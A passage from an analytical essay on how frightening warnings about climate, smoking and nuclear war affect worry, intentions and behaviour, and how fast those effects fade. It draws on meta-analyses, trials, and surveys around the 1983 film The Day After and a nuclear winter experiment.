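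Experimental results also conflict. According to Błaszczyk and Dyczek, Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies, while Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. On balance, new threats seem to draw attention away from older ones more than they reduce worry about them. Evensen and colleagues suggest that, since the recession, climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If they are right, a less familiar danger may be easier to displace. The difference between attention and worry also matters to whether AI extinction stories distract from present harms, since a story could take up news coverage without making anyone less concerned about those harms.

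### When climate distress goes with action

Many people's distress about the climate lasts far longer than a mood induced in an experiment. Researchers usually measure this distress with a questionnaire by Clayton and Karazsia. According to *Adolescents’ impairment due to climate anxiety is associated with self-efficacy*, the questionnaire covers problems such as nightmares about climate change, difficulty concentrating, and worries that interfere with work or time with friends.

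People who score higher on eco-anxiety questionnaires tend to do more to protect the environment. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combines 20 studies with 34,206 participants and finds an average correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow bell curves, about 58% of people with above-average anxiety also take more action than average. The correlation was stronger for public action such as activism (0.36) than for private action such as recycling (0.22), and stronger among adults (0.30) than adolescents (0.18). But results varied so much between studies that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some groups more anxious people may do less than calmer ones.

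People with more climate anxiety also tend to be less happy. *Meta-analysis on climate anxiety and wellbeing* gives a correlation of −0.30 between climate anxiety and psychological well-being. The German science news service idw reports in *Study* (2025) that a Leipzig team led by Clara Kühner found that climate anxiety was associated with lower well-being, but also with more individual and collective action and more support for climate policy. People can therefore be distressed about climate change and still act on it.

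None of these correlations shows that anxiety makes people act. Caring deeply about nature may make someone both more anxious and more active. Action may also cause anxiety, as *Examining the relationship between ecological anxiety and pro-environmental behavior* points out, because people who work on a huge problem keep noticing how little their own efforts change. Part of the correlation may also arise because the anxiety scale itself asks people about their behaviour. In *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, the part of the scale about motivation and behaviour predicted action most clearly, while the parts about distress had weaker links that depended on the method of analysis. The Salzburg experiments avoid these problems, and in them distress had no detectable effect on intentions.

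Very high anxiety may be associated with withdrawal. *When climate anxiety motivates versus paralyzes* (2026) describes a survey of 1,205 Dutch people in which those with moderate anxiety reported the most environmental action, and those with low or high anxiety reported less. This pattern resembles Janis's inverted U, but the survey compared different people at one time, so it does not show that more fear would make a moderately anxious person stop acting. A high score on the usual questionnaire also means trouble with sleep and work, which may lead a person to do less of everything.

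Evidence is mixed on how anxiety relates to a sense of agency, which might seem to explain why some anxious people act and others withdraw. In *Scoping review*, which covers research on children and young adults, three studies linked hope or a sense of agency to more climate anxiety, while two linked anxiety to pessimism or low self-efficacy. Both could be true, since some people may worry because they think the outcome depends on them, and others because they think they can't affect it.

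### Whether it is right to frighten people

Anxiety is unpleasant whether or not it leads to anything, and Dorison and colleagues argue that anyone who evaluates a message should count it as a harm. A smoker frightened by a warning gains a better chance of saving her own life, but a twelve-year-old frightened by a film about human extinction has no vote or influence over a government. On this view, frightening people who can do almost nothing hurts them for the sake of a cause they did not choose.

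The reply is that hiding a true danger wrongs people too. A doctor who conceals a fatal diagnosis to spare a patient distress takes away her chance to get a second opinion or decide how to spend her last months. Citizens who don't know about a danger cannot vote on it. Their powerlessness may even come partly from their ignorance, because people who are powerless alone can sometimes change a policy together, but only if enough of them know about the danger. Anders's duty to warn others makes most sense as a duty to give people the information they need to make these choices and act together.

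This reply justifies telling people the truth, but not necessarily in the most frightening way. Both groups in the COVID-19 experiment received the same advice, and the gain frame caused less anxiety with no measurable drawback. A communicator who has two equally honest and effective versions should use the gentler one. With extinction, there may be no such choice, because a gain frame needs a remedy that people can benefit from. A soothing account of a danger that has no remedy could mislead people about how bad it is.

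Some advocates would answer that the stakes justify almost any amount of fear, but this argument can rest on benefits too small to measure. Suppose a film gives ten million people one bad night each and reduces the chance of a war that would kill a billion people by one in a million. On average it saves 1,000 lives, one for every 10,000 bad nights, and many people would accept that. But no experiment could detect so small a change, or show that the film had not raised the risk by the same amount. The same reasoning could be used to justify nearly every frightening film, including those that do harm.

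A common compromise is to frighten people only when the message also gives them something useful to do. That may make them more likely to act but still distress them. In a study by Helminen and colleagues, negative beliefs about the climate seemed to affect people most if they thought that ordinary people could influence political decisions. The researchers had expected the strongest effect among people who felt politically powerless, but they did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

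## How long the effect lasts and whether it reaches behaviour

A film about nuclear war can influence a vote on a treaty six months later only if some of its effect on viewers lasts that long and changes what they do. Few researchers have waited long enough to find out. Tannenbaum and colleagues knew the delay between message and questions for 244 samples, of which only 27 were questioned more than two weeks later. The table gives the average effect at each delay, with the number of samples in brackets.

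| Delay | Message mentions death | Message does not |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.16 (70) | 0.34 (124) |
| 1 to 14 days | 0.79 (5) | 0.02 (18) |
| More than 14 days | 0.35 (14) | 0.46 (13) |

The average effect of messages that don't mention death drops to 0.02 by the following week and then rises to 0.46, higher than on the first day, probably because each row contains different studies. The 18 samples behind the 0.02 include an effect of −1.23 from Skilbeck and colleagues and one of 1.42 from Wurtele and Maddux, so the average depends heavily on which studies happened to measure the effect after a week. The 13 samples behind the 0.46 include the vaccine experiment, with an effect of 3.01. Leaving it out lowers the average to about 0.25 if each sample counts equally. Five of the 14 late samples for messages that mention death come from one study by Smith and Stutts, which split its participants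 by sex and again by ethnicity. The groups add up to 155 people by sex and 140 by ethnicity, so most of these people probably count twice.

Studies with long delays also tend to measure different outcomes from those with short delays, because researchers can ask for opinions about a vaccine immediately but have to wait to count vaccinations. To trace how an effect declines, researchers need to question the same people twice, or show everyone the same message and randomly assign them to answer at different times.

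### Two experiments with stories

In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) surveyed Americans who were neither the most alarmed about climate change nor the most dismissive of it, once just after they read a short story and again a month later. Some read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in a future drought, and others read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realistic story about people who avoid thinking about the climate. A control group read a story by David Foster Wallace. Readers of either climate story initially gave the issue a higher priority and were more concerned that it would harm them personally. Schneider-Mayerson describes these immediate effects as small to medium in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*. A month later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Researchers who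 surveyed cinema audiences again some weeks after a climate film saw similar fading.

The experiment shows that most of the change probably disappeared, but not that all of it did, because an effect that is no longer significant may still be above zero. Schneider-Mayerson argues that one short story gives a lower limit for what climate fiction can do, because people usually read whole novels and also encounter the subject elsewhere. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

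By contrast, Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, found that false claims in a story influenced readers more after two weeks than straight after reading. They gave German participants a 19-page story about a student whose kidnapping turns out to be a prank. Its characters make claims in passing, half of them false, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. A control group of 23 people read an unrelated story. Half the participants gave their ratings straight after reading and the other half two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, those who had read a false claim endorsed the truth 0.34 points less than the control group straight after reading, and 0.61 points less after two weeks.

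Psychologists call it a sleeper effect when a message becomes more persuasive over time. Readers at first give a claim little weight because they remember that it came from a made-up story, but later they remember the claim and forget where they read it. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish this from a relative sleeper effect, in which a message from a trusted source loses influence until it has no more than one from a distrusted source, and neither message becomes more persuasive. For example, a documentary about nuclear war might persuade viewers more than a thriller does on the night they watch it, but no more than the thriller a month later, even if the effects of both fade.

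The evidence that fiction's influence grew is weak. Only 29 readers answered at each time, and the increase was 0.27 points, with a margin of error of about 0.36 either way. Appel and Richter's statistically significant result came from a comparison that also included a small rise in agreement with the true claims. The evidence that false beliefs survived for two weeks is much stronger. Appel and Richter also cite an experiment by Gibson and Zillmann on car-jacking, in which descriptions of individual cases distorted people's view of the crime more after a week than immediately.

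The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why their results differ. People often hear about climate change, so other news soon competes with a story about it, but few will hear within the next fortnight that exercise is good for the lungs. A viewer of *A House of Dynamite* might likewise stop feeling dread within a month but still believe that interceptors often miss. If so, film-makers should take particular care over the background facts in a disaster film. This is a guess, since Appel and Richter did not ask about any danger to society.

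### How fast political persuasion fades

Political scientists have measured decay more directly. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, randomly varied when and how heavily a candidate for governor advertised in different parts of Texas. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect had largely disappeared about a week later. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), by contrast, found in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that opinion articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change lasted at least a month. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had people discuss political issues with AI systems. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in opinion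 remained.

The elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, may explain why some changes in attitude last longer than others. On this model, an attitude lasts if the person has thought about the arguments and connected them with what she already knows. A change that depends on a passing impression, such as liking the speaker, soon fades. Unlike a thirty-second advertisement, an opinion article gives its reader an argument to work through. A film's effect may also fade, because a viewer absorbed in the story may have little attention left for its arguments.

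Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, tested whether the effect of stories fades faster than that of other messages. They combined 14 experiments, 12 of them on health, that compared a story with another kind of message, such as a brochure, and questioned people immediately afterwards and again later. Stories were slightly more persuasive, by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 at the follow-up, about two months later on average. Four of the experiments measured behaviour at the follow-up, where stories had an advantage of 0.15, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.28.

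Oschatz and Marker conclude that the effects of stories and other messages fade together. But if both kinds of message lost the same share of their effect, the gap between them would shrink. For example, if a story starts with an effect of 0.40 and a brochure with 0.26, halving both effects reduces the gap from 0.14 to 0.07. If the gap stays the same, either both lost the same amount or neither lost anything. The comparison cannot show which, because it includes no group without a message.

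Another of Oschatz and Marker's results suggests that the advantage does shrink. Across experiments with follow-ups from one day to six months, it was 0.002 smaller for each extra day. They call this close to zero, but over 60 days it adds up to 0.12, most of the advantage they found. The figure is rounded and comes from comparing different experiments, so it has the same weakness as Tannenbaum's averages. The safest reading is that the effects of stories do not fade much faster than those of other messages, though nobody has shown that they don't fade.

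### From intention to action

Someone who still wants to ring her senator a month later may not do it. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies. The correlation falls to 0.22 when researchers take past behaviour into account. People who already go to campaign meetings usually intend to go to the next one and then go, which raises the correlation without showing that the intention caused them to go. The lower figure is more relevant to existential risk because most people campaigners want to reach have never done what the campaigners are asking.

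That figure cannot show what happens when a message changes someone's intention. To find out, researchers have to strengthen the intentions of a randomly chosen group and see whether its behaviour changes. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, found 47 such tests. According to McDermott's (2016) summary, an increase of 0.66 standard deviations in intentions led to an increase of 0.36 in behaviour, so the effect on behaviour was a little over half the effect on intentions (0.36/0.66 ≈ 0.55). In a later meta-analysis of experiments on exercise, Rhodes and Dickau found increases of 0.45 in intentions and 0.15 in behaviour. The effect on behaviour was only a third of the effect on intentions, perhaps because exercise takes repeated effort.

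These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of a warning's effect survives. Suppose a film about nuclear war strengthens viewers' intentions to ring their senator by 0.24, the average effect for messages about the environment and society. Suppose too that 40% of this remains a month later, as in the experiment with AI conversations, and that 55% of what remains reaches behaviour:

0.24 × 0.40 × 0.55 ≈ 0.05

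If 1% of viewers would have called a senator's office anyway, and willingness to call follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations raises the share to about 1.15%. The office might notice the 1,500 extra calls per million viewers, even though no ordinary experiment could detect the difference.

The estimate may be too low, because Webb and Sheeran's experiments already included some time between intention and action, so the calculation counts part of the fading twice. Fear appeals also had an average effect of 0.27 on behaviour where researchers measured it directly, but this method would predict only 0.17 from their effect of 0.31 on intentions. On the other hand, 0.24 seems near the top of the reasonable range for a warning about existential risk. An effect of 0.06 would lead only about 350 extra people in a million to ring.

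Researchers could replace such estimates with measurements by recording what people do. Cameron Brick, who studies climate engagement at the University of Amsterdam, told Lit Hub in *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction* that environmental scientists have only recently begun to study behaviour instead of asking people what they intend to do or remember doing. Actions also differ in how much they achieve. A teacher in Texas told Schneider-Mayerson that Barbara Kingsolver's climate novel *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her priorities, after which her household began using recyclable shopping bags. A study could correctly count this as a change in behaviour, though the change would hardly benefit the climate.

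### A warning on every packet

Graphic warnings on cigarette packets are the best test of repeated exposure, because smokers see them each time they reach for a cigarette. In the trial by Brewer and colleagues, warnings with pictures led more smokers to try to quit than text-only warnings did. After four weeks, 5.7% of smokers in the picture group had not smoked for at least a week, compared with 3.8% in the text-only group.

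*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer trial with a less promising audience, daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. The researchers randomly assigned 359 smokers to three groups and sold them cigarettes online for three months. One group of 118 received packets with Australian warnings, which showed a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby and throat cancer. Another 125 received plain olive packets, and 116 received their usual brand.

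Smokers with graphic packets thought more about quitting. Their average on a four-point scale from "never" to "always" rose by as much as 0.60 points, compared with 0.34 among those with their usual packets. But all three groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and saliva tests showed no difference between them. After three months, 5.5% of smokers with graphic packets had gone 30 days without a cigarette, compared with 4.7% of those with their usual packets.

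The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Strong and colleagues excluded the smokers most likely to quit because of a warning. About half of their participants' cigarettes came from elsewhere, in ordinary packets, and everyone regularly received questions about smoking and health by text message, which may have made even the comparison groups think about quitting. The trial was also small. An 80% chance of detecting the difference in quitting that Brewer found would require about 2,000 smokers in each group. The results of Strong and colleagues are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the odds of quitting to nearly a fourfold increase. Together, the trials suggest that a repeated warning can prompt some people to try to quit, but that few of those who aren't ready will stop because of it.

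Repeated exposure also weakens the effect. A study by Li and colleagues, described in the review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, followed smokers in Australia, Canada and Britain and found that the warnings lost impact over time in all three countries. Rotating two sets of pictures did not seem to help, although larger warnings may have lost impact more slowly. Evidence on whole populations is mixed. Strong and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis that linked graphic warnings to less smoking and another, covering 60 countries, that found no link.

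The warning picture on a cigarette packet also has an advantage that no film about extinction can match, because the smoker sees it when she can act on it by putting the packet away. Someone who sees a picture of a burning city on her way to work has no similarly immediate way to act on it.

### What could make an effect last

If an attitude fades before anyone can act on it, a campaigner can renew it, help people strengthen it themselves, or ask for action while it is still strong. Repetition is a way to renew it. Suppose that each monthly warning adds 0.24 to an audience's support for a treaty and that 40% of any effect survives the month. After many months, the effect just after each warning approaches

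0.24 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 0.24 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.40

and falls to 0.16 before the next one. Four months after the warnings stop, about 0.01 is left. This assumes that the tenth warning moves people as much as the first, which the cigarette studies make doubtful. The experiment by Skilbeck and colleagues gives no encouragement either, since the effect was −0.99 after one exposure to a frightening message and −1.23 after several, although each figure comes from fewer than fifty women. Schneider-Mayerson's call for a constant stream of climate stories is therefore reasonable but largely untested.

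Discussion might make the effect last longer, because explaining a view to someone else requires thinking it through. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla had canvassers in Miami hold ten-minute conversations with voters, who talked about times when others had judged them for being different. The voters became less prejudiced against transgender people, and the change lasted at least three months. But these conversations were about prejudice and were not meant to frighten anyone. Discussion after a film about AI could also introduce viewers to objections they hadn't thought of, so it might shorten the film's effect as easily as prolong it.

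Researchers have more thoroughly tested the effect of giving people a specific action to take. Leventhal's tetanus plan made students more likely to get vaccinated, and similar plans work in politics. Nickerson and Rogers's *Do You Have a Voting Plan?* (2010) describes an experiment before the 2008 presidential primary in Pennsylvania, in which callers asked people when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. These questions raised turnout by about four percentage points among the people reached, while ordinary encouragement had no significant effect. A climate story can also lead directly to a small action. *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* reports an online experiment with 1,085 British adults, which used video, audio and written versions of a story whose hero took deliberate steps to help the environment. The videos increased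 donations, and a donation is not undone if the donor's worry later fades.

An organisation could combine repetition, discussion and action. A viewer who joins a local group on the night of the film has a meeting to attend the following week, where other people expect her. Once her fear has gone, she may keep coming because she likes the members or has taken on a job. This would explain how a brief shock could produce years of campaigning, but neither Tannenbaum and colleagues nor Oschatz and colleagues compared messages with and without an organisation to join. A researcher could test it by showing the same film in many towns, inviting audiences in a randomly chosen half of them to join a group that meets the next week, and counting how many people are still active after six months.

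## Films and warnings about nuclear war

In November 1983 American peace groups came close to running that trial, but without a random half of the towns as a control group. The television network ABC was about to broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, and the groups invited people across the country to watch it together and then get involved. Researchers carried out dozens of studies around the broadcast, which provide unusually good evidence of how a vivid depiction of nuclear war affects a whole country.

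### What viewers saw and what both sides predicted

The film aired on 20 November. In *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, Overpeck (2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, then a record for a television film. Powell (2023) describes the plot in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*. In the first hour, a farming family prepares for a daughter's wedding and a Kansas City doctor goes to work, while news bulletins report a growing crisis with the Soviet Union. Then missiles rise from silos among the farms, with Soviet missiles due about half an hour later. The bombs fall in a three-minute sequence that shows people and animals burning to nothing. The rest of the film follows the survivors as radiation sickness sets in. At the end, the dying doctor finds a stranger camping in the ruins of his house and shouts at him. The stranger offers him an onion, and the two men embrace.

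The film-makers wrote in a closing caption that they hoped these images would inspire nations and their leaders to prevent such a war. They did not say how, so the film is not a fear appeal in the strict sense. They also called it apolitical, although the director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar". He was alluding to officials in Reagan's administration who had described nuclear war as survivable. One had said that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

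Supporters of a nuclear freeze, who wanted both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, expected the film to win them recruits. Janet Michaud, an anti-nuclear campaigner, said that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives also expected the film to have a large effect, but thought it would be harmful. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria", and David Gergen, the White House communications director, thought that many viewers would feel hopeless.

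### Three surveys of the same film

On the evening of the broadcast, a team that included William Adams of George Washington University telephoned random national samples before and after the film. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports the results. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman used a panel, questioning the same people before and after the film. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of the research, summarises their results. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards.

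| Study | What changed | What did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Crossen and colleagues | More people declined to call either Reagan or a Democratic rival likelier to preside over a nuclear war | Views on armaments and on how likely or severe a nuclear war would be |
| Feldman and Sigelman | People thought more about nuclear war and were gloomier about its aftermath; some worried more | Policy preferences |
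| Schofield and Pavelchak | Salience and intentions to act rose; sense of efficacy and desire to survive a war fell | Policy preferences |

Crossen's team concluded that the film had not transformed anyone's views, while Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that its impact was substantial. Much of this disagreement comes from what they measured. Crossen's team focused on opinions about weapons and war, which hardly changed in any of the three studies. Schofield and Pavelchak also asked how people felt, how often they thought about the subject and what they intended to do. Fiske cites more than a dozen reports that found no effect on policy preferences, whether researchers asked minutes, days or months after the broadcast. A 1972 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had found the same combination of greater anxiety, less desire to survive a nuclear war and unchanged views on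 policy.

Support for a mutual freeze may have stayed the same partly because about 77% of Americans already favoured one. If the film had converted a tenth of the rest, support would have risen by only 2.3 percentage points. A survey of 500 people before and another 500 after has a margin of error of about five points, so it probably would not have detected the change. But opinion on defence spending was much more evenly divided, and it did not change either.

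Adams also polled viewers of *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series about a Soviet occupation of the United States, which conservatives hoped would have the opposite effect. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports that the share of his sample who thought military spending was too high went from 45% to 42%, while the share who thought it too low stayed at 15%. The occupying troops in the series travel under a United Nations flag, yet approval of the United Nations went from 49% to 50%. Lenart and McGraw, however, found that watching *Amerika* moved several attitudes in a conservative direction.

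Salience can mean how readily an issue comes to mind or how important people think it is compared with other issues, and *The Day After* seems to have raised only the first. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 after it. Viewers became more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, they rated it no more important than before. According to Fiske, the increase in naming nuclear issues faded within several weeks.

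### Why people who missed the film changed too

Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found occurred across their whole sample, including people who had not watched the film. They attribute this to the controversy around it. Feldman and Sigelman's panel study lends some support to this explanation, since people thought more about nuclear war if they had read about it in newspapers or discussed it. But people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to read about it, so this doesn't prove that reading changed them.

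The shared change also makes the film's own effect easy to misjudge. If worry rises from 50 to 60 points among viewers and from 45 to 55 among everyone else, a researcher who looks only at viewers will attribute a ten-point rise to the film, while one who compares the two groups' changes will find no effect. The broadcast, as a national event, might still have caused the whole rise in both groups, but so might something else. Three days after it aired, for example, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. Crossen's team avoided this problem by finishing on the same night, but therefore missed any conclusions people reached after arguing about the film at work.

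Such timing may explain some conflicting findings that the choice of questions cannot. Crossen's team found no change in how likely people thought nuclear war was, but Schofield and Pavelchak report that their respondents' estimates did change. Fiske's review, published three years before their article, found essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy, while they report a fall.

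That fall matters because the same respondents became more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Under Witte's model, we would expect weaker intentions from frightened people who had lost confidence that they could help. The greater salience of nuclear war may have strengthened intentions more than the loss of efficacy weakened them. The two averages may also reflect different people, with some viewers resolving to act while others gave up. The article's abstract describes the reactions as depressive and lists the reduced desire to survive among them. That change need not be a sign of depression, because watching survivors die slowly for an hour gives viewers a reason to prefer a quick death.

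Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested the paralysis prediction directly. He expected students to be less intent on stopping nuclear war after seeing a film that offered no way to prevent it. Instead, the 63 students he questioned before and after generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons. Students who had not seen the film became more favourable to nuclear warfare, which most other studies did not find.

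Few people took action that a politician would notice. According to Overpeck, the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls, but ABC reported only about 1,000, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Fiske found no flood of letters or calls to Congress, the networks or the newspapers. People did ring anti-nuclear groups, including Physicians for Social Responsibility, an organisation of doctors, mostly for information. These calls were a real change in behaviour and useful to groups seeking members, but they were far from changing a vote in the Senate.

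### The panic that did not arrive

Several organizations prepared for mass distress among viewers. The National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents, telling them not to let children watch alone. Education Week (1983) reported that teachers were receiving questions for the next day's lessons, such as "How did it make you feel?" ABC opened a telephone line for upset viewers, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for the following day.

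Some viewers were badly upset. A ten-year-old girl who seemed to be watching alone rang a Washington television station, and a viewer in Houston said he had nearly passed out. But the helplines were mostly quiet. "We anticipated a panic," one operator said, adding that people seemed to have reacted thoughtfully. Overpeck notes that many newspaper reports opened with distraught viewers even when they also described just as many calm ones, so anyone who read only the first few paragraphs would have been misled. The warnings may also have caused some of the distress. Fiske describes an experiment by Baumann and colleagues in which the public expectation that the film would be upsetting probably increased its emotional impact.

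Six months later, journalists asked high-school students in New York and Chicago what they remembered. One, about to vote for the first time, said nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their vote, partly because of the film. Another said his friends had talked about it for a few days and considered it a flop. A handful of interviews can't show which reaction was more common, though the surveys suggest it was the second.

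Worry and despair also have different political consequences. Powell describes a 1986 analysis by Diamond and Bachman of surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics. Those who thought annihilation likely and doubted that humanity would survive were less interested. The two attitudes were uncorrelated, so a student could worry a great deal without despairing. This evidence suggests that some fear caused by the film could have been useful to a democracy, whereas Gergen and Rusher treated any such fear as harmful.

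### How the freeze movement used the broadcast

The freeze groups offered viewers ways to discuss their fear and act on it. According to Overpeck, they sent local organisers kits for viewing parties, with discussion questions and advice on talking to reporters. They wanted advertisements to carry local telephone numbers so that callers would reach a nearby organiser. One leader suggested displaying the American flag to counter the idea that peace campaigners were unpatriotic. A group called the Day Before planned a hundred community forums to release the energy it thought lay behind people's psychic numbing. In Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the film takes place, more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil.

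All this resembles the approach supported by the experiments on tetanus and voting, which is to encourage a specific action, soon, among people one knows. But it reached only a small part of the audience. ABC refused to sell one group advertising time during the film or for 48 hours afterwards. Most viewers next saw a discussion programme in which the host, Ted Koppel, asked Secretary of State George Shultz whether American citizens could do anything. Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies. When Koppel asked again, Shultz avoided the question.

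The administration had prepared for this. *The Day After*, a White House memorandum of 3 November (Hopkins, 1983), shows that staff had seen the film more than two weeks before the public did. Powell describes a plan of 9 November to supply sympathetic columnists with talking points and radio programmes with defence officials. Hanni (2016) argues that the campaign shifted the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to the best way of preventing one, a question to which supporters of a strong deterrent had a ready answer. The surveys fit this account. Between Crossen's two samples, the share of people who named neither Reagan nor Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. The team calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, though declining to blame Reagan is a rather weak form of support for him.

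It is hard to say whether the organising had a lasting effect. A George Washington University poll found support for the freeze unchanged. Physicians for Social Responsibility claimed that more people wanted to get involved, but cited no research. The movement had peaked in June 1982, when hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York, and it declined in the later 1980s, though it might have declined sooner without the film. Overpeck concludes that the broadcast "motivated popular action, if not political change", and that campaigners already engaged in the dispute used it for their own ends. To find out whether the effect lasted, we would need to know how many people who came to a viewing party were still members a year later, and how many similar people joined in towns without one.

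### Films and presidents

A film that has little effect on the public might still matter if it moves one person with the power to act. In *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), an article by the Boston public broadcaster GBH, the media scholar David Craig discusses his book, which credits the film with helping to end the Cold War. The main evidence is that Reagan saw the film before it aired and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed", as quoted in Mental Floss' *When The Day After Terrorized 100 Million Viewers*. Four years later, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their countries' ground-based intermediate-range missiles.

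The diary also records Reagan's conclusion that his government had to do "all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure that a nuclear war never happened. He already believed both. In a radio address in April 1982 he had said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The film cannot have given him the idea of removing all land-based intermediate-range missiles, which is essentially what the 1987 treaty did, because he had proposed it in November 1981, two years before the film was shown.

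Reagan did not change course in the following weeks either. He deployed Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe as planned, believing they would push the Soviet Union to negotiate. Overpeck writes that Reagan also ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield. If the film contributed to that order, its clearest effect on policy was to advance a programme that many freeze supporters opposed.

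The film could still have made Reagan keener to reach an agreement, but he had other reasons that autumn. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and in early November Soviet commanders had come close to mistaking a NATO exercise for an attack. The treaty is also hard to imagine without Gorbachev, who did not come to power until 1985. No document shows how much the film influenced Reagan compared with these events, and he may not have known himself.

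There is better evidence that *WarGames*, released in June 1983, influenced policy. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* that Reagan watched it at Camp David and, a few days later, asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, after officials reviewed the matter, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a policy for protecting the government's computers and telecommunications.

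Here each step leads to the next, and the directive addresses the danger Reagan had asked about. The film prompted his question and his own experts supplied the evidence, so the film did not have to persuade him of anything. He could also act on their answer by signing a directive, which gave him the self-efficacy that a viewer in Kansas lacked. Yet the directive might have come without the film. President Carter had issued one on telecommunications security in 1977, and the Pentagon had opened a computer security centre in 1981. In the summer of 1983 the press also gave heavy coverage to a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Kaplan's account supports at most the claim that *WarGames* brought the problem to the president's attention earlier, and perhaps made the directive broader or quicker.

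Histories of this kind can establish that a leader saw a film, how he said he felt and whether he then asked for action, but not what he would have done without seeing it. They are also prone to selection bias, because Reagan watched several hundred films as president and writers remember the ones that seem to fit a later decision. A campaigner could reasonably arrange a screening for a president, since it costs little and might prompt a useful question, but it would be unwise to count on the president drawing the campaigner's conclusion.

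### One minute on nuclear winter

Researchers can more easily randomize who sees information in a survey than who watches a national broadcast. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) reports a January 2023 online survey of 3,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail around the world. Half of the participants in each country answered questions about nuclear winter and spent a minute looking at two graphics. These gave estimates from a 2022 study, in which a full-scale war between the United States and Russia starves about five billion people. Ingram told participants that scientists dispute the scale of the effect.

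All the participants then read fictional news reports in which Russia explodes three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people, and said how far they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

| Support for a nuclear strike | Saw the graphics | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 157 of 750 (20.9%) |
| United States | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 158 of 750 (21.1%) |

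*Public awareness of ‘nuclear winter’ is too low given current risks* (2023), a summary by CSER, the Cambridge centre where Ingram worked, reports that support was 13% lower in Britain and 16% lower in the United States. These are relative differences, equal to about 3 and 4 percentage points, so the graphics changed the answer of roughly one person in thirty.

With groups of 750, chance alone can produce a gap of about four points, so neither country's result is convincing by itself, although Ingram describes the results as statistically significant. In the two samples combined, support fell 3.3 points, from 21.0% to 17.7%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. If willingness to retaliate follows a bell curve, this is an effect size of about 0.12, which is small but worthwhile for a minute of reading.

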